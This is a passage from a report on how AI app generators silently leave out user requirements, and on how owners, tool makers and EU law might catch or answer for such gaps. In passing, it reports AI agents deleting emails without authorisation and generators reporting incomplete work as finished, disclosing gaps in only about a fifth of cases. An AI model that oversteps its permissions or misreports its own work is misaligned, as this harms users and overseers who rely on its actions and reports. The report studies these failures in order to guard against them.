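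Faults that researchers introduce to break particular rules are also easier for a rule checker to catch than faults that arise in ordinary use. The rules could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures in the first study (48%). The test apps had 300 to 900 lines of plain JavaScript and HTML. The tool cannot fully check apps built with React or Vue, two common frameworks that create much of the screen while the app is running. No vibe coders have tested the tool yet, so it is unknown whether they would write the right rules.

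### Whether it could catch a wrong date format

For the invoicing app, the owner could click the save button, the date field and the date on the invoice to produce this rule:

`P(w(invoiceDate, r(dateField)) | A(saveButton)) = 1`

The tool checks where a value comes from, but not how the code changes it. It could catch an invoice that always shows today's date instead of the one the owner entered, but it would miss a wrong date format, because 04.03.2026 and 03/04/2026 both come from the date field. For the same reason, it would miss the fault that turns a price of 1.234,50 into 1,23 €.

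The tool might do better with tax. A rule could require the VAT amount to depend on both the price and the product's tax rate. If a later change made the app charge 19% on everything, the check would fail because the VAT amount would no longer depend on the product's rate. But the owner can write this rule only if the app has a tax-rate field to click on. The first version had none, so the tool could not have exposed the original omission this way.

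The approach therefore seems better suited to catching regressions than to checking first versions. However, the researchers tested each rule only on single versions of an app and left tracking rules across versions to future work. The owner still has to run the app to check dates, amounts and anything else with an exact expected result.

### A routine for every change

The routine has four parts. Nobody has tested them together, but there is some evidence for each.

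The owner keeps one list outside the chat of every requirement, including the canaries, with its test and expected result. When they deliberately change a requirement, such as extending the payment period from 14 to 30 days, they replace the old requirement and its expected result. Otherwise the list contradicts itself, and the old test will fail even though the change is correct.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which a small model read only the user's messages, copied any standing instructions into a separate list and added that list to each summary. Ordinary summaries kept between 1% and 12% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation, while the list contained 90% to 95%. They then gave a model questions with two possible answers, only one of which followed a standing instruction. The model chose that answer about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries,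 little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

The benefit would probably be smaller in a coding session. The researchers inserted a single instruction into a very long conversation, often joined together from shorter ones on similar topics, and ordinary summaries lost far more there than in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. But a list takes almost no effort to keep, and an owner who writes it doesn't depend on a model to recognise what belongs on it.

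*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from programming. It tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds of changes. Agents scored about 50 out of 100 on the four tasks where project documents held the lasting requirements, compared with about 21 on the others. Four tasks are a very small sample, and they also differed from the rest in content.

**Supply the list with every change.** The request should say whether it adds to an existing rule or replaces it. For the American customers, it could read:

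> Customers in the United States get invoices in English with dates as MM/DD/YYYY. This is an addition. All other invoices stay in German with dates as DD.MM.YYYY. Everything on the attached list must keep working. Before you write any code, tell me which items on the list this change could affect. If an item seems to conflict with the change, ask me and do not drop the item.

This would have made the relationship between the two scheduler rules explicit. It doesn't guarantee that the generator will follow them, since repeating the instruction about emails still left 13 sessions with unauthorised deletions. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Better prompts produced cleaner code at the start, but the code still got worse with each extension. No setup passed every checkpoint of even one problem.

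**Rerunning every acceptance test and checking every canary after each change helps the owner catch requirements that the change broke.** Testing only the new feature would miss them. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of breaking any given requirement. In an app with 20 requirements, one change breaks 0.4 of them on average, which is easy to overlook. If the owner doesn't retest, about 3.7 will be broken after ten changes (20 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰)), and it will be hard to tell which change broke which requirement.

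The owner can check the canaries first, because a missing one shows that the change affected more than intended. Even if they are all present, the acceptance tests are still necessary. After a small change, such as a new logo, an AI checker that can operate the app could run most of these tests while the owner personally checks the tax and the dates. It also helps to make one change at a time, because if a test that used to pass now fails, the latest change is the likely cause.

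Before each change, the owner saves a copy of the version that passed every test, either through the website's version history or by downloading the code. If a test fails after the change, the owner reports the failure to the generator. If two reports don't fix it, it is probably better to restore the saved version and request the change again in a new session, with the list attached. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, a second report fixed only 18 of the 638 stages that were still failing after the first.

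Shen and colleagues provide some support for going back to an earlier version. In 57% of the rounds that agents failed when building on their own earlier work, the same agent succeeded when it started from a correct version. This share rose from 15% in the first round to more than 80% after the twelfth, which suggests that accumulated damage matters more as a project gets longer. But the study ended each task at its first failure and counted all later rounds as failed, so the 57% probably includes rounds that the agents never attempted. The correct versions also came from the researchers' own solutions, and the study did not test restarting from an agent's last good version.

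Restoring the code may not restore the data. If the owner has created 30 invoices since saving the old version, that version may be unable to read them, or the restored copy may not contain them. The owner should back up the invoices separately and try the restored version in a spare copy of the app before relying on it.

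## Deciding whether to release, and who answers for the result

Suppose that after several repairs the invoicing app passes the tests for five of its six requirements. Its specification fidelity is 83%, but the owner can't decide whether to use the app from that number alone, because some requirements matter more than others. If the German interface fails only because one button still reads "Save", the owner can accept that. If the date format is wrong, many customers will misread the due date. If the 7% tax rate is missing, a customer who orders €1,000 worth of books pays €120 too much, but invoices for furniture are correct.

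Suppose the missing requirement is the 7% rate for books. The owner can write book invoices by hand and use the app for everything else. This works only if nobody forgets, so it is safer to have the generator make the app refuse to invoice books, and then to check by trying to invoice one. If the app refuses, the owner can reasonably start using it. A wrong date format has no such workaround because every invoice has a date, so the owner should wait for a repair. It is best to decide before testing which requirements are essential, because a tired tester may be tempted to call the last gap minor.

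A rough estimate can show whether a requirement that seems to work deserves another check. The expected loss is the chance that the requirement is missing, times the number of failures before someone notices, times the cost of each failure. Suppose an AI checker has reported the 7% rate as present, which leaves a 3% chance that it is missing, and the firm would send ten book invoices before a customer complained. If each wrong invoice costs the firm €120, the expected loss is €36, so a one-minute trial invoice is well worth doing. Because a refund can't undo an injury, the estimate is of little use when a single failure could injure someone.

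### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

Doctors who build their own software have proposed a way to sort it by risk. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, describe three tiers:

- **Tier 1** is for personal tools that use no patient data and have no bearing on clinical decisions. The builder's own testing is enough, with a record of the prompts.
- **Tier 2** is for a team's administrative tools, such as a staff schedule. A second person reviews the logic, a named person maintains the tool, and the IT department knows about it.
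- **Tier 3** is for tools that face patients, handle identifiable data or could directly influence treatment. They need formal validation and a review by the institution, and the law on medical devices may apply.

A tool can move up a tier without any change to its code, for example when colleagues start using it or someone enters patient data.

Two of the paper's examples suggest that builders may underrate the risks of their tools. One is a calculator that counts the weeks since a patient's last eye injection. Ong and colleagues put it in Tier 1 because only its developer uses it and the arithmetic is simple. But doctors use that interval to decide when the next injection is due, so a wrong answer could affect treatment. The other is a calendar that tells patients when to take eye drops after surgery. Ong and colleagues put it in Tier 2 for now and plan a review before the first trial with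 patients.

Nobody has tested whether the tiers prevent harm. They also don't consider whether a mistake can be reversed, which matters a great deal outside medicine. The following table adds this:

| Use | What a silent omission could cause | Can someone put it right? | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private reading list | A lost or wrongly sorted entry | Yes, in a minute | The user's own tests |
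| A shop's invoices | Wrong tax or due dates on many invoices | Usually, with corrected invoices and refunds | The user's tests, and a tax adviser's check of the rules and some printed invoices |
| A clinic's dosing tool | A patient receives the wrong dose | Perhaps not | The user's tests, a pharmacist's tests, a programmer's review and the clinic's formal approval |

The same fault can belong in any row. If a program ignores the decimal comma, a book price of 12,50 € becomes 1.250,00 €, which the customer will question. A dose of 2,5 mg becomes 25 mg, which a nurse in a hurry may give.

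Even a small business needs a programmer for some features, such as customer logins, which the owner can't fully test from the screen. It also needs one for an app that makes payments or deletes records on its own, because the first failure may be impossible to undo. An invoicing app that runs only on the owner's computer needs less checking.

### A report on each requirement

Much of this work would be easier if the generator's closing message accounted for each requirement separately. Users could ask tool makers for a report like this:

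| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice numbers are consecutive | Built | Three invoices created after a cancelled draft have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Dates appear as DD.MM.YYYY | Uncertain | Correct on the invoice and in the list; nobody has tested the export |
| VAT at 19% and 7% | Not built | A book for 100,00 € produces 19,00 € VAT |

The report should call a requirement "built" only if the owner can reproduce a result from the running app that shows it, and "uncertain" otherwise. It should also identify the version it describes, because the next change to the app may make the report wrong.

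A generator's report is not enough without evidence, since the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of their incomplete reviews. The evidence should therefore come from a separate process that operates the app. If a tool maker gives a generator a better score for every line marked "built", it rewards the generator for marking missing features that way too. Scoring the accuracy of the report avoids this, and the tool maker can measure accuracy by including requirements that it knows the app doesn't meet.

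Replit, which builds and hosts apps, publishes a table that divides duties between the company and the user. The company is responsible for writing the code and providing regression testing. The user is responsible for stating what the app should do and verifying that the code is correct. No entry covers telling the user which stated requirements the app lacks.

### Linking requirements to code

Engineers in regulated industries such as aviation and medical devices have long had to show which code implements each requirement. They call this *tracing*. Records of these links often sit in a separate spreadsheet and go out of date as the code changes. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, proposes putting them in the program itself:

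1. A tool reads the approved list of requirements and creates a named piece of code for each, such as VAT_7 for the reduced tax rate.
2. The programmer or code generator refers to VAT_7 in the code that calculates the reduced tax, and again in the test for it.
3. If someone withdraws the requirement, the tool first marks VAT_7 as outdated, which triggers warnings, and later deletes it. Any code that still refers to it then fails to build.
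4. A report counts the references to each requirement.

The reference count is the most useful part for the invoicing owner, who can check it without reading code. If VAT_7 has no references, the second tax rate may well be missing. The tool can also compare dates and flag a requirement changed after the last edit to the code that refers to it.

But a reference doesn't prove that the code meets the requirement. A function could refer to VAT_7 and still charge 19%, and the app would still build. Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". It can also raise a false alarm when code meets a requirement without referring to it. The only evidence is a worked example and Schlathölter's use of the tool on its own development, with no measured results. The tool currently supports Java, C and C++, but JavaScript, the common language of web apps,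 would probably need extra checks.

In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what tracing contributes when AI agents do all the work. One of their system's five agents clarifies the requirements, one designs the program, one writes the code and one tests it. The fifth maintains a graph that links each requirement to parts of the design, and those parts to the code. When it finds a missing link, it asks the others to fill the gap, for up to three rounds. The researchers illustrate the kind of omission this should prevent with a program for editing entries about cultural sites. ChatDev, an older multi-agent system, wrote the program but left out the required condition that the agency must have logged in.

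Researchers tested TraceDev on 125 detailed descriptions of what users do, taken from a tourism system and a school system. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev's programs passed 53.6% of the tests for the tourism system and 56.8% for the school system. Programs from the better of two rival methods passed 23.4% and 24.7%.

The researchers then removed one agent at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on the tourism system. Without the tracing agent, the share of tested behaviour that an AI judge could find in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. Without the testing agent, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%, although the average program length barely changed (from 416 to 409 lines). Tracing seems to help get features into the program, and running the program seems to help get them working.

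The main results show the same difference. With Gemini, the judge found about 72% of the tested behaviours in the tourism code and 70% in the school code, but only 54% and 57% worked. So roughly a quarter of the behaviours that seemed present in the first system, and a fifth in the second, failed when run. Both models are old and another AI model wrote the tests, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between what the judge found and what worked. TraceDev's graph leaves out the tests, so it can't show whether the code for a given requirement has passed one. For an owner who can't read code, a link from each requirement to a test result would be more useful than a link to a file.

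### What reviewers gain from a written list

A programmer's review also has limits, as a small study in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) shows. Five reviewers with three to ten years of experience each examined two AI-written banking services, reading the code without running it or using AI. For one service they had an approved specification with 20 named rules, for example that a transfer must not create or destroy money. For the other they had only a description of its operations. Which service came with the specification varied between reviewers. By the author's count, one service had 11 real departures from the rules and the other had 10.

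| Average result | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a named rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time per review | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification didn't help the reviewers find more faults, and using it took them much longer. It did let them name the rule that the code broke, instead of repeatedly noting that they "could not tell whether the behavior was intended". Ninety reviews by AI models showed the same pattern, and they found about 38% of the departures from the specification with or without it.

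The 0% was inevitable because reviewers without a list had no rules to cite. Five people are also too few for firm conclusions. The article gives a p-value of 0.043 for the differences in time and in findings tied to a rule, but an exact version of the same test can't go below 0.0625 with five people. The author presents the study as a pilot.

A list may still help people find omissions. An experienced programmer can guess many banking rules, such as that money shouldn't vanish during a transfer. A list should help more with requirements that nobody can guess, such as the invoicing owner's 14-day payment term, though the study didn't test this.

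Even with the full specification, the reviewers missed nearly half of the departures from it, so a programmer's review should supplement tests of the running app, not replace them. The InfoQ article recommends the extra effort for regulated, long-lived systems and advises against it for throwaway scripts.

Citing a specific requirement also makes it easier to settle who has to act. A generator or contractor can answer "this looks odd" by calling it intentional, but "the app breaks requirement 4" is a clear request for a repair. The invoicing owner's list of requirements can serve as the record if it also shows the app's version, the result of each test, the known gaps, who checked what, and who decided to release the app. If a customer later complains about a tax line, the owner can see whether anyone tested it.

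### Who bears the loss

The app builders' contracts place most of the risk on the user. Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since August, users are "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". The company provides its service "as is", accepts no liability for errors in AI output, and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. These limits apply only as far as the law allows. Users also pay for each AI attempt, normally without a refund even if the result is incomplete.

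Lovable users may not enter sensitive data, including financial account numbers, unless their plan or a separate agreement permits it. Read literally, this clause could cover the bank details that the invoicing owner's firm prints on its invoices.

The *Terms of Service* (2026) of Base44, an app builder owned by Wix, are similar. The company doesn't promise that the generated app will meet the customer's needs, and disclaims responsibility for the app's accuracy and completeness. It advises against using the output in high-risk fields such as medicine, law and finance. The customer also has to deal with any claims from people who use the app. In a plain-language summary of the changes, Base44 (2026) tells users to review AI output independently before relying on it.

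European law will soon override such terms in some cases. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved this date a day earlier, so older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give "after 9 December".

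The directive gives rights only to natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage. These are death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Most of what an invoicing app can do wrong therefore seems to fall outside it:

| Loss | Does the directive appear to cover it? | Who bears it at first |
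|---|---|---|
| The firm receives payments a month late | No | The firm, which can try to claim under its contract with the app builder |
| A private customer pays €120 too much VAT | No | The customer, who can ask the firm for the money back |
| A patient is injured by a wrong dose | Yes, if a defect in the tool caused the injury | The patient, who can claim compensation from the tool's manufacturer |

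A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A missing upper limit on doses could meet that definition, but a missing tax rate would not.

For the patient's claim, the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a private clinic that builds a dosing tool and uses it on patients probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the app builder also qualifies, perhaps as the maker of a component, because the directive's definitions don't mention AI code generators. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit what a liable company owes the patient under the directive, so a cap like Lovable's would not reduce that amount. A manufacturer that controls a product's software also remains liable for defects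 that later updates introduce, including dangerous regressions.

Silent omissions could be hard to prove. The injured person normally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction", but a dosing tool that displays the wrong number with no sign of an error may not qualify. Two other rules may help the claimant more. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. A clinic could use a report on each requirement to do so, though a report that lists a known and dangerous gap would support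 the patient's case.

### Warnings, and duties for those who can test

There is a good case for leaving much of the responsibility with users. The owner knows what the firm sells, which customers need English invoices and how long they have to pay. Replit similarly argues that when a published app has faults, only the user knows what "fixed" means in their situation. If a company had to guarantee every app, it would charge more or refuse many requests, and people who want a reading-list app would pay for the risks of apps that calculate drug doses. Users can also choose not to use their apps for dangerous tasks.

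But a warning only helps people who can act on it. Replit advises users to read the code the agent wrote, especially the parts that handle logins and data, but people who can't read code can't follow this advice. Tool makers can test with far less effort than their customers. A company can write one test for German number entry and run it on every app built for German customers, whereas each app owner would have to discover the problem alone. The company can also count how often its generator reports a missing feature as built, which no single customer can do.

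Requiring the tool maker to report accurately seems a better starting point than requiring it to build everything correctly. The maker would test the app against the user's stated requirements and common local conventions, and tell the user what is missing or uncertain. The user would remain responsible for requirements specific to them that they never stated. A firm that uses the app on customers or patients would have to obtain as much evidence as the possible harm warrants, because it chose that use.

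Companies could respond to such a duty by marking everything "uncertain", much as they now warn that AI can make mistakes. Publishing how often each status appears, and how often "built" turns out to be wrong, would expose that tactic. Testing would cost money, which would burden a small app builder more than a large one. It would make sense to apply the duty first to apps that handle payments, health or other people's data.

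### What an approval is worth

All of these arrangements end with a person approving the app, but that approval can be very weak evidence that the app is complete. In an invented example, 30% of apps have a serious silent omission. An owner who tries each app briefly approves 95% of the complete ones and 90% of the incomplete ones, because the two look much alike. An approved app then still has about a 29% chance of a serious omission. If the owner runs acceptance tests and so approves only 20% of the incomplete apps, the chance falls to about 8%. The same principle applies to anyone who approves work they can't judge, because others learn nothing from an approval that person would have given either way.

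Naming a responsible person settles who has to answer for a failure, but it doesn't help that person notice one. Under a scheme proposed on InfoQ, for example, the AI generates the code but a human is always accountable for it. Replit similarly asks users to treat approval of an agent's sensitive actions as "a real review, not a click-through", but the two may be the same in practice for a user who sees only a technical description and a button.

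The checks behind an approval also have to be independent of the system that did the work. The owner of the invoicing tool can check it with an old invoice and a calculator. For a dosing tool, the clinic's manager can't judge the code or the pharmacology, so they should see the pharmacist's test results, the programmer's findings and the list of known gaps, all for the version the nurses will use. If any of these is missing, the manager has good reason to refuse to sign.
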